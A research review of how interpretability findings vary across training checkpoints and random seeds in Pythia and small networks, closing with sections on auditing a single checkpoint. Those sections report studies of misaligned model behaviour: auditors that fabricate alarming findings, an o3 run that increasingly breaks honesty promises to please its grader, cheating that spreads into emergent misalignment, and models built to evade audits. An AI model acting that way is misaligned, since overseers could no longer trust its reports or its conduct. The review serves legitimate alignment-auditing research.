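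Stecher and colleagues suggest that researchers could identify future carriers at step 1,000 from the features' activity alone. Given one future carrier and one other feature, their predictor ranks the carrier higher about 80 percent of the time. But because carriers are rare, most of its top picks in Pythia-160M were wrong. Of the 37 features it rated most likely, 4 turned out to be carriers, nine times as many as expected by chance.

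### A layer where the SAE stops working

Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active SAE features in one late layer of Pythia-160M dropped from 612 to 39 while the model's loss kept falling. A researcher comparing the two checkpoints might conclude that the layer had lost most of its features.

Stecher and colleagues examined the activations directly and found that the largest values had shrunk about sevenfold and the variance had become concentrated in far fewer directions. The effective number of directions fell from 84 to 28, and then to 13 by the end of training. The SAE could no longer represent the layer, and in the finished model, replacing the layer's activations with its reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average.

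Training the SAE ten times as much gave 38 active features instead of 37 at the final checkpoint, so too little training did not cause the collapse in active features. The last layer examined in Pythia-410M showed no such collapse. The change in Pythia-160M is real, but counting SAE features misrepresents what changed. Measuring reconstruction quality at each checkpoint would have revealed the problem.

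### Circuits that keep their algorithm

A circuit could survive even if its individual features or heads change. Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they took the smallest set of connections they could find that reproduced at least 80 percent of the model's performance on a task. The tasks included choosing the right name at the end of a sentence about two people and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

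The relevant heads formed at about the same time as the abilities. For the task with names, name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes. The circuit for the task with years uses successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday. These heads became weaker later in training, but the models did not get worse at the task. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been doing this job, each with a larger effect.

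A closer study of the circuit for names indicated that the algorithm persists while the heads that carry it out change. Circuits in larger models were more stable, although their components could still shift late in training. Circuit size also varied considerably between checkpoints, probably in part because of the search method.

Ge and colleagues later found that components also took over from one another within a grammatical task, though they studied features rather than heads. Their work is not a full replication, because they did not test whether the algorithm stayed the same.

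The evidence that the algorithm stays constant has two weaknesses. Tigges and colleagues scored heads on roles that researchers had already described, so they could have missed a new kind of component. Also, when a circuit reproduces 80 percent of performance, a second mechanism could account for the remaining 20 percent.

This approach is of little use on a plateau, because a circuit has to reproduce a share of the model's performance, and there is almost none to reproduce before the model can do the task. Tigges and colleagues note that circuits from early checkpoints are generally not meaningful for this reason. Their finding is therefore about how circuits persist after they form, and it gives little information about structures that grow unnoticed before then.

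### Mechanisms that fade, change or outlast their use

The algorithm a model uses for a task sometimes changes during training. In 2023, Singh and colleagues studied small transformers on synthetic tasks where a model can either work out an answer from examples in its prompt or recall it from its weights. According to Barez and colleagues, the models first learned to use the prompt and later relied on their weights, while the training loss was still falling. The amount of regularization affected how long they relied on the prompt.

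A researcher who examined such a model midway through training would correctly find that it learned from its prompt, but this would no longer be true later. Someone with only the final checkpoint could wrongly conclude that this training setup never produces the ability. The ability appears only if items in the training data occur in clusters and many of them are rare. Large language models still learn from their prompts at the end of training, so the loss of this ability in these small models may not carry over to them.

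Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that induction heads can become function vector heads during training, so the same component takes on a different function. The head at first copies a particular token from earlier in the text, and later adds a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite of the word". Biderman and colleagues describe the change as models relying less on induction heads for a task once they have memorized the task in their weights.

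Ablation alone could miss this change. If a head matters at both checkpoints, removing it reduces performance both times, and a researcher might assume its function has not changed. To detect the change, the researcher would have to test what the head does, for example by checking whether it still copies tokens in random repeated sequences.

A structure can also remain visible after it has stopped being useful. Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class, such as pictures of dogs, which made them an attractive starting point for interpretability. According to Biderman and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that such neurons harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues showed in 2023 that they are left over from early training. These neurons are easy to label in the finished network, but they are a poor guide to how it classifies images. Researchers need earlier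 checkpoints to identify them as leftovers.

Some properties of a model's behavior also peak and then decline. Barez and colleagues describe a period in which several kinds of attention head specialize at once. At about that time, the model's predictions are most useful for estimating how long people take to read each word. They later become less useful for this, even as the model gets better at predicting text.

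### Whether plateaus or saddles are responsible

None of these studies measured whether the network was near a saddle point, and most of the changes don't coincide with a plateau in the loss. The loss kept falling while the small transformers stopped using their prompts and the late layer of Pythia-160M changed shape. The grammar features in Pythia-1B kept changing while accuracy was flat, but accuracy had leveled off because the model had already learned the task. That differs from a plateau before learning, when the network has yet to find a solution.

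The changes around step 1,000 are the best candidate for a saddle escape. The model first approaches the lowest loss it can reach using only token and token-pair frequencies, then forms features that lower the loss further. Small transformers similarly plateau at a partial solution before they form new structure.

This timing has other possible explanations. Pythia's learning rate rises until step 1,430 and then declines, so training conditions also change at about this time. He et al. found that halving this warm-up period did not noticeably shift the development of the output matrix in a small model, but they did not test features in the middle layers. Models may also learn common patterns first simply because those patterns provide more training examples.

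A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out saddles. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a network learns many separate abilities, each suddenly, but at different times because some are more common in the data than others. Their combined effect is a smooth loss curve. They also suggest that attention heads, which start out interchangeable, may take on different roles through the same kind of process that moves a network from saddle to saddle, but they say researchers have not fully established this link in realistic transformers.

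Varying the size of the starting weights would help show whether a saddle or the pattern's low frequency in the data delays learning. If a saddle causes the delay, smaller starting weights should lengthen it by an amount that theory can predict in simple networks. An explanation based only on frequency gives no reason to expect this. Changing how often the pattern appears would not settle the question, because under both explanations the model should learn a more common pattern sooner. The public Pythia checkpoints can't provide the starting-weight test, since it requires training new models that differ only in the size of their starting weights.

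## What changes when the same model is trained again

Much of the evidence from Pythia's checkpoints comes from one run of each model size. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, to find out how much the results depend on the random seed. With the five originals, there are 50 runs of 154 checkpoints each. The seed determines both the initial weights and how the code shuffles documents and packs them into training sequences, so these runs can't separate the effects of the two.

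### Fifty runs of Pythia

Among models of the same size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests followed nearly the same course in all but two runs. Most of the improvement came after step 1,000. Accuracy then dropped somewhat between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all but the largest size.

The runs agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two runs give identical answers. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On questions with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs choose the same answer 63 percent of the time. The early peak may come from word frequencies, which all the runs learn first. Two finished runs with the same score can therefore get different questions right, and a circuit that explains one run's answers may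 not explain the other's.

The researchers also trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. Probe scores rose mainly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, with little variation between seeds, and the curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. These results show that the runs acquire similar amounts of information at similar times, but a probe trained on one run may still fail on another. In linear networks, a rotation between seeds is enough to make it fail.

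The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Both had spikes in their training loss and sudden drops in accuracy. If size made no difference, both outliers would be among the ten largest models only about 4 percent of the time. Instability may therefore increase with size, but two runs are weak evidence. A researcher with only seed 3 could have seen the problem in its loss curve, but could not have known how unusual it was.

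For heads that attend to the previous token, Trott found an average correlation of 0.99 between the growth curves of models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But in the 14-million-weight runs, the strongest such heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. The timing could also differ by a few hundred steps between runs without being detected, because there is no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

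*Start Making Sense(s)* also reports similar timing across Pythia's 14-million-weight and 410-million-weight models for heads that may help a model distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. It is harder to compare which layers the heads are in, because the larger model has four times as many layers.

### Runs that split into two groups

The Pythia runs reach similar average accuracy, but runs can differ sharply on an ability that a model is only just able to learn. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

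As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one network per size could see either a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seed. The networks also needed a minimum depth, since those with one layer never succeeded, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on.

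Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model. They replaced the last attention layer and output matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

| Share of multiple-choice questions in the training data | Accuracy across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near zero for most |
| 10% | One group near zero, another at 25% (guessing) or above |
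| Above 20% | Around 25% or above for all |

The low group had not learned to answer in the required format. With a model three times as large, a 10 percent share was enough for every seed. These runs all started from one pretrained network and shared most of their features, so the experiment doesn't show how much 80 separately pretrained models would differ.

The loss on the test questions also fell into two groups, so the split isn't an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong. But the training loss formed a single smooth distribution across seeds, so a researcher couldn't have used it to tell which group a run belonged to.

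Larger models don't always give more consistent results across training runs. Zhao and colleagues also trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. Only the second rule is correct in English. When 90 percent of the other training sentences favored the correct rule, most three-layer networks scored around 70 percent on examples that distinguish the rules, because they applied neither consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored zero.

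These comparisons use models from the end of training, and some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more steps. If so, the two groups would differ in when they learn rather than in what they eventually learn. Training some of the failed runs for much longer would help settle this.

### The same answers from different mechanisms

Models from different training runs can behave the same on all ordinary data but differ internally, and the difference may show only on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A network could do this by checking only that there are equally many opening and closing parentheses, or by also checking that they are properly nested. Both rules gave the same answer on every training string, but they give different answers on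 a string such as "())(", which has two of each but closes a parenthesis before opening it.

All 270 networks were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings. On strings where the nesting and counting rules give different answers, some networks followed the nesting rule, others followed the counting rule, and a small group judged each string by its first symbol. The researchers varied the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay, with 15 runs for each combination, so the seed explains only part of the variation. Among two- and three-layer networks, some learned nesting and others learned counting, depending partly on the seed.

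Li and colleagues then asked whether a network's attention on familiar strings could predict the rule it would use on unfamiliar ones. They looked for heads that track violations, which are positions where more parentheses have closed than opened so far. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule, as expected. The researchers then removed the pattern by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions, and the result surprised them.

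| Type of head | What it attends to | Effect of removing the pattern on use of the nesting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-detecting | Violations | Weaker |
| Sign-matching | Violations if the string ends on one, otherwise the other positions | Stronger |

Both types of head predict the nesting rule, but only the violation-detecting heads support it. A researcher who ablated a sign-matching head in a single network would find that the head interferes with nesting, and might conclude that its presence does not indicate the rule. Only a comparison of many runs can show that sign-matching heads and the nesting rule tend to occur together. Ablation on familiar strings would have revealed little about either type, since it lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percent on average.

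Changing the seed can even reverse the result of an interpretability method. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes an activation for each patch and for an extra "class token". It usually classifies the image using the class token's activation. Researchers often apply the final classifier to the patch activations too, much as the logit lens applies the output matrix to earlier layers. This produces a map of scores, and for a picture of an elephant, they expect the "elephant" scores to be highest on the elephant.

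Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, found that training the same model again with a different seed can change whether its explanation maps highlight the object. They call a model's maps aligned if the object scores higher than the background in at least two thirds of images, inverted if it does so in fewer than one third, and unexplainable in between. They trained small vision transformers to match artificial images with vectors, using three seeds for each of 81 settings. In at least one setting, the three seeds produced one model of each kind. In others, one seed gave inverted maps although that setting usually gave aligned ones, or the reverse. Models trained on the same task performed similarly whichever kind of map they had.

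The researchers also prove that a toy transformer can give exactly the same answers with any of the three kinds of map. In a simplified version, say the elephant's patch holds 4 units of evidence for "elephant" and three background patches hold 1 unit each, for a total of 7. Attention adds α times this total to every patch and to the class token, which starts at zero. The classifier then divides everything by α. The class token gives 7 whatever the value of α, while a patch gives 7 plus its own evidence divided by α.

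| α | Class token | Elephant patch | Background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 11 | 8 | Aligned |
| −1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | Inverted |
| 100 | 7 | 7.04 | 7.01 | Almost flat |

The loss depends only on the class token, so it doesn't favor any value of α. Something else in training must determine α, and in the experiments it was partly the seed.

The seed doesn't always matter this much. The main comparison included 26 publicly available or newly trained CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with captions. All of them had inverted maps, so this kind of training seems to have a strong tendency to produce inverted maps. Most image classifiers had aligned maps, but DeiT-S/16 scored the object above the background in only 1.4 percent of images, while classifying 91 percent of the images correctly. There was only one run of DeiT-S/16, so its inversion could come from its training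 method or its seed.

### Reaching the same stage at different steps

Two runs can also look different at a given step because one is ahead of the other. In the two-weight network, a run that starts at 0.001 follows the same curve as one that starts at 0.01, but 2.3 units of time later. When the run that started at 0.01 is halfway to the solution, the other has covered only 1 percent of the distance. A researcher who compared them at that point could report that only one had learned the task.

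Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, developed a way to compare training runs by stage. They computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states and estimates how likely each state is to follow another. Fitting the model to 40 runs of a task shows whether they all pass through the same states.

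Training runs on modular addition took several routes to generalization. The fastest went directly from the initial state to the one in which the network generalizes, while slower runs passed through one or two extra states and generalized thousands of steps later. The weights shrank by an intermediate amount on the direct route, and by less or more on the others. The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how long it took to generalize. That figure uses complete runs, so it doesn't show that the time can be predicted in advance.

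By contrast, all 40 runs of an image classifier went through the same states in the same order. This difference came from the training setup, not the tasks. When Hu and colleagues removed two components that stabilize the image classifier, its runs split between two routes, which took an average of 3,530 and 7,260 steps. When they added a stabilizing component to the addition network and used smaller batches, it learned about 30 times faster and every seed took the same route.

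Van der Wal and colleagues applied the method to Pythia. Ordinary runs moved through the states in order, while the two outlier runs of the 410-million-weight model returned to an earlier state as their accuracy fell.

Two runs in the same state don't necessarily contain the same mechanism. The statistics measure the weights' size and spread, so two addition networks could share a state without using any of the same frequencies. A researcher can use the states to choose checkpoints from comparable stages, but still has to examine the features or circuits directly.

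A simpler approach is to line runs up at a milestone, such as the step where each reaches 50 percent accuracy. The milestone shouldn't depend too closely on the mechanism under study. If a circuit produces the correct answers, lining runs up by accuracy will make the circuit seem to form at the same stage in every run.

Averaging runs without lining up their jumps in accuracy can hide how sudden those jumps are. Suppose ten runs each go from zero to full accuracy in a single step, one at step 5,000, the next at 6,000, and so on up to 14,000. The average climbs by ten percentage points every thousand steps, a gradual rise that no single run shows.

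Not every run has to show a jump. In an informal 2026 experiment, a toy network had to compress several features into two dimensions. Only about five of 20 seeds showed a plateau followed by a clean jump in the number of dimensions in use. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere between 9 and 49 percent, but a single run with this textbook pattern was clearly not typical.

It can also be hard to tell whether two runs differ in timing or in outcome. Some of the one-layer parenthesis networks that Li and colleagues trained without weight decay ended up judging strings by their first symbol. Others ended up counting, but for periods during training their accuracy on unfamiliar strings matched that of the first-symbol networks. An intermediate checkpoint of one run can therefore resemble the final checkpoint of another, and the checkpoint alone doesn't show whether the network will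 change with further training.

### When an outcome becomes fixed

Researchers can find out when a run's outcome becomes fixed by forking the run. They copy a checkpoint, continue training each copy with a different order of data, and compare the resulting mechanisms. If the mechanisms differ, the outcome was not yet fixed at that checkpoint. If they are all the same, earlier training had probably fixed it.

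The two-weight network has solutions at u = v = 1 and u = v = −1. A run that starts with both weights at 0.01 normally reaches the positive one. Suppose noise from the data shifts both weights by −0.03 at some point. At the start, this would move them to −0.02 and send the run to the negative solution. After time 1.1 both weights are above 0.03, so the same shift can no longer change their sign or the solution the run reaches. The loss is still on its plateau at that time, having fallen by less than 0.2 percent.

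Linear mode connectivity is a way to compare two forks without knowing what mechanism to look for. It measures the loss along the straight line between their weights,

(1 − λ)A + λB, with λ going from 0 to 1,

where A and B are the two sets of weights. If the loss stays low all the way, the networks are in the same basin, a connected low region of the loss. A high barrier suggests that they have reached different solutions. Between the two-weight solutions (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), the loss is only 0.008 at the midpoint. Between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), it rises to 0.5 at the midpoint, which is the saddle at the origin.

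Two networks can behave identically and still have a barrier between them. The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same output for every input, but their hidden activations have opposite signs, so a probe trained on one would give reversed answers on the other. In larger networks, swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the function unchanged but can create a barrier. The order of neurons is arbitrary in separately started runs, so a barrier between two such runs is weak evidence of different mechanisms. Forks are easier to compare because they inherit the same neuron order from their shared checkpoint.

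Frankle and colleagues used forks in this way in 2020 and found that standard image classifiers settle into one basin early in training. Near the point where an ability emerges, outcomes fall into groups, which Biderman and colleagues link to different basins and internal mechanisms. They base this link on separate studies, including those on clustered outcomes and parenthesis networks. A stronger test would measure behavior, barriers and circuits in one set of forked runs.

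For interpretability, the most direct version would be to look for a particular circuit in every fork. If 10 of the 20 copies from step 1,000 have the circuit, but all 20 from step 5,000 do, its formation became very likely somewhere between those steps. The copies all share the same initial weights and early training, so finding out what other seeds would have done still requires independent runs.

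### How many runs a general claim needs

Suppose a mechanism appears in a fraction p of all possible runs of a given training setup. The chance of finding it in all of n independent runs is pⁿ. If this is below 5 percent, the observed result would have been surprising, so the 95 percent lower bound on p is the value at which pⁿ = 0.05, or

p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs examined, all with the mechanism | Lower bound on its frequency |
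|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A mechanism found in one run could therefore appear in only one run out of 20. Even if all ten Pythia runs of a given size shared a mechanism, up to a quarter of further runs might lack it.

The calculation assumes that the researcher chose the mechanism before looking at any of the runs. Usually, the researcher finds it in one run and then checks others. The first run shouldn't count, because the researcher picked the mechanism after seeing it there. If the researcher then finds it in four more runs out of four, the lower bound is 47 percent rather than 55.

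Likewise, a mechanism missing from all of five runs could still appear in up to 45 percent of runs, even assuming that the tool would have found it wherever it was present. A small set of runs is also likely to miss a minority outcome. If 10 percent of runs learn a different rule, five runs will all follow the majority rule 59 percent of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one exception.

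The bound applies only to new seeds of the same setup. The ten Pythia-160M runs share an architecture, training data and a learning-rate schedule, so they aren't a random sample of language models. The experiments with stabilizing components showed that changing any such setting can alter how much the seed matters.

These limits are less severe when theory or other evidence explains why a mechanism should recur. For example, the mode equation predicts the order of learning in every run that meets its assumptions, so a few runs are enough to check it. No comparable theory exists for most circuits in language models.

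### Which descriptions recur

Whether two runs share a mechanism depends on how precisely we describe it. Trott distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond: they do the same job, occupy similar positions, develop at similar times, connect to other components in similar ways, or lie in similar regions of weight space. Trott regards doing the same job as the minimum requirement. Each of the others is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

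In modular addition, what changes between runs depends on the level of description. Individual neurons don't correspond between runs, and the frequencies usually differ too. If one run picks five of the 56 possible frequencies at random and another picks four, they have none in common 68 percent of the time.

The seed decides the frequencies because the complete addition table favors none of them. Doubling every number in the table, modulo 113, gives another correct table, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). This only rearranges the symbols, and the network starts with no information about which symbol stands for which number. But doubling also turns frequency 14 into frequency 28, and other multipliers turn it into any other frequency. Random choices, such as the initial weights and the selection of training pairs, therefore have to determine which frequencies the network learns.

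The five networks that Nanda and colleagues examined all used the same general method, adding numbers by using rotations. If we exclude the network in which they discovered this method, the other four give a lower bound of 47 percent on how often their setup produces it.

Even the algorithm can change when a model is trained again. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described an alternative that averages the two numbers' points on the circle instead of multiplying their sines and cosines. The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between the two angles, so it still depends on the sum. But its distance from the center shrinks as the points move apart, so the signal is weaker for some pairs than for others. Small changes to the architecture or starting weights could switch a network from one algorithm to the other. Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle, so a researcher who looked only at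 the embedding could not tell them apart.

Descriptions that don't depend on arbitrary numbering or rotation are generally more likely to hold across runs. For example, an attention head's job recurs more reliably than its position, and a linear network's modes recur more reliably than its neurons. Even these descriptions may not hold, however, because runs can learn different rules while reaching the same training accuracy, as the parenthesis networks did.

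Comparing the algorithms learned in different runs normally requires someone to work out each one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid this. The method makes altered copies of each model by changing only components outside the circuit for a task, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then tests whether a model's activations resemble those of its own altered copies more than those of the other model. If they don't, the two models probably share an algorithm.

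They checked the method on transformers they had programmed to recognize permutations by six known procedures. Pairs of sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, where 1 means indistinguishable, while a sorting and a counting procedure scored 0.01. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, Pythia and GPT-2 models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the two families use different algorithms.

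Different seeds could cause a problem for the method Sun and Toneva used to compare different models. The method measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. No linear transformation can turn waves of frequency 14 into waves of frequency 35, so two addition networks that use the same algorithm with different frequencies would probably get a low score. A high score is therefore better evidence that two runs share an algorithm than a low score is that they don't.

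## What an audit of one checkpoint can establish

Audits usually concern one network, the one a developer is about to release. An auditor searches it for X, which might be a circuit that recognizes tests or a tendency to cheat on them. From the result, the auditor could make any of four claims:

- This checkpoint contains X.
- This checkpoint does not contain X.
- Later checkpoints will be the same.
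- Another run of the same recipe would be the same.

Timing or run can change a finding in four ways, and the table shows which of them would threaten each claim. The table assumes that the auditor examined the exact weights the claim is about.

| Claim | X not yet formed | X too weak to detect | X later replaced | X specific to one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains X | No | No | No | No |
| Does not contain X | No | Yes | No | No |
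| Later checkpoints the same | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another run the same | If runs differ in pace | Yes | If runs differ in pace | Yes |

If X has not formed yet, the claim that this checkpoint lacks X is true. The claim is misleading only when someone applies it to a later checkpoint.

Researchers who trace a model's behavior back to its training data face the same choice of question. Biderman and colleagues point out that some methods for doing this estimate what would happen if the model were retrained on different data, while others estimate how each example contributed to one particular model. The answers can differ, and researchers often confuse the two questions in their papers.

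### What fixed weights settle

A released model's weights don't change, so a structure in them can't disappear later and a missing one can't form. An auditor who finds X in the released weights can therefore say that the model contains X without examining earlier checkpoints or other runs. If the developer trains the model further after the audit, even briefly, the audit supports a claim only about the earlier checkpoint.

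The finding can still be wrong if a probe detected information that the model never uses, or if the auditor reported something that isn't there. False reports are a serious problem with automated auditors, which are language models that question another model over many turns. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained such auditors on models with hidden behaviors. An auditor rewarded for finding concerning behavior learned to manufacture alarming results, and one rewarded for naming the hidden behavior learned to state conclusions it had not established.

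Training an auditor worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and when the training included models with nothing to find. A small auditor trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms.

Showing that X is absent is harder. Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, a test in which the auditing systems that developers use largely failed on models deliberately made hard to audit. How much an auditor can learn from a failed search depends on the method's sensitivity, the chance that it finds X when X is there. Suppose the auditor initially estimates a 10 percent chance that the model contains X, and the method never raises false alarms. After a search that finds nothing, that estimate should fall to 5.3 percent if the sensitivity is 50 percent, and to 1.1 percent if it is 90 percent.

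Sensitivity also depends on the inputs, because the same weights can produce a behavior in one setting but not another. A model might reason about how its work will be scored when it writes code, but not in ordinary conversation. An auditor who tested only conversations could find no sign of this behavior.

### A trait that grew during one run of o3

Most of the evidence so far comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows and often includes reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This stage comes last, so its changes matter most for an audit shortly before release.

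In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its users and developers wanted or what it believed the grader would reward. Both aims usually lead to the same answer, so ordinary tests can't separate them.

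To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs. One copy read invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. They swapped the two preferences in the other copy's documents. Each copy read about 20 million tokens, including news articles, memos and papers. The documents described only what the grader and the leaders preferred, not how any model behaved, so the copies could not simply imitate an example.

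In one test, a model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An auditor with only the early checkpoint would have correctly concluded that the model responded weakly to its estimate of the grader's preferences. That conclusion would have been badly wrong for the late checkpoint.

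Højmark and colleagues also tested whether late models simply absorb new documents better. In 14 coding evaluations about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, they set the preferences of users, company leaders and EU law against one another, without the grader. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. Better absorption would have widened all the gaps, so it probably isn't the main explanation. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

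The two checkpoints scored almost the same on the researchers' tests for this trait. They reasoned openly about their graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Someone who compared only these rates could have concluded that the trait was stable.

Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models they had trained to please a known authority. Changing the models' beliefs about one authority at a time failed. For example, a model trained to please company leaders read that EU law required a certain style and inferred that the leaders wanted it too. Making the models believe that the two authorities had opposite preferences removed this confusion, and the method identified the right authority for every model in a test with short programs. Such a check makes a positive result more credible. But the method measures altered copies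 of a checkpoint, so a claim about the original still assumes that the extra training changed little besides the beliefs.

The o3 result comes from one run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a first, informal attempt to replicate it, used public checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this casts little doubt on the o3 measurements, but it is a reason not to assume that every reinforcement learning recipe has this effect.

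Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models that learned to cheat on their tasks also misbehaved more on unrelated prompts. This spread from a narrow behavior to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment. In Højmark and colleagues' own tests of the open model gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to cheat shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Comparing two models can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. Researchers would need to repeat the measurement on checkpoints between them to find out.

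### Why traits spread in reinforcement learning

A trait can spread even if the grader never rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The average amount of the trait then changes by

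Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The other term covers changes in how much of the trait the same answer has. This term is zero for traits visible in the text, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it.

Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers flatter the user, and 70 percent of those are correct, compared with 50 percent of the others. The grader rewards only correctness. If an update makes every correct answer 1.1 times as likely, wrong answers have to become 0.89 times as likely for the probabilities to add up to one. The share of flattering answers still rises from 10 to 10.4 percent.

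Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained the model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarded only correct answers, and varied how often the suggestion was right. They then measured how far a wrong suggestion could sway the model. Over 100 updates, the changes they calculated from the equation closely matched those they measured in separate samples.

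This agreement is not very surprising, because the equation follows from the definitions. The experiment mainly tests whether researchers can estimate the equation's terms from a limited number of answers. Calculating ω requires the next checkpoint, so an auditor with only one checkpoint can't use the equation to forecast the next one. The auditor could still check whether high-scoring answers at that checkpoint show more of the trait than low-scoring ones, which would suggest whether the trait will increase or decrease next.

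Traits inside the network are harder to handle. Soubki and colleagues also followed features from a sparse autoencoder, but they trained only the layers above the one they were reading. That layer's activations for a given text therefore could not change, whereas in ordinary training they do.

### Rare traits can grow unnoticed

If answers with a trait keep the same advantage, the trait's odds grow by a constant factor with each update. Suppose the trait starts in one in 100,000 answers and its odds rise by 5 percent per update. The last column gives the chance that an auditor who reads 1,000 answers sees the trait at least once.

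| Update | Share of answers with the trait | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.13% | 73% |
| 200 | 15% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 96% | Almost 100% |

A trait's share follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a linear network. A trait that never appears can't spread this way, much as the two-weight network can't leave the origin if it starts exactly there. But the equation holds for any training update, whatever the shape of the loss, and a trait can stay rare for a long time and then become dominant without a saddle point. A good match with the equation is therefore not evidence of one.

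*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework attributes changes in how common a trait is to these pressures, not to escape from a saddle.

The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate at the end, and this threshold is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. If real training behaves like this, an auditor can't dismiss a trait just because it is rare before reinforcement learning begins.

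The research group Geodesic focuses on a model's alignment-related properties just before heavy reinforcement learning, at what it calls the pre-RL alignment checkpoint. Its post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple model to illustrate rich-get-richer dynamics, in which a strategy with an early lead tends to extend it. An audit of this checkpoint could therefore help predict the model's later behavior, even though the developer will never release those weights.

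Some evidence suggests that later checkpoints are predictable. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single dominant direction in the weight changes accounts for over 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning, and that the weights move along it almost linearly. This held across eight models and seven training algorithms. Extrapolating from a short early period made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping over 96 percent of the reasoning performance.

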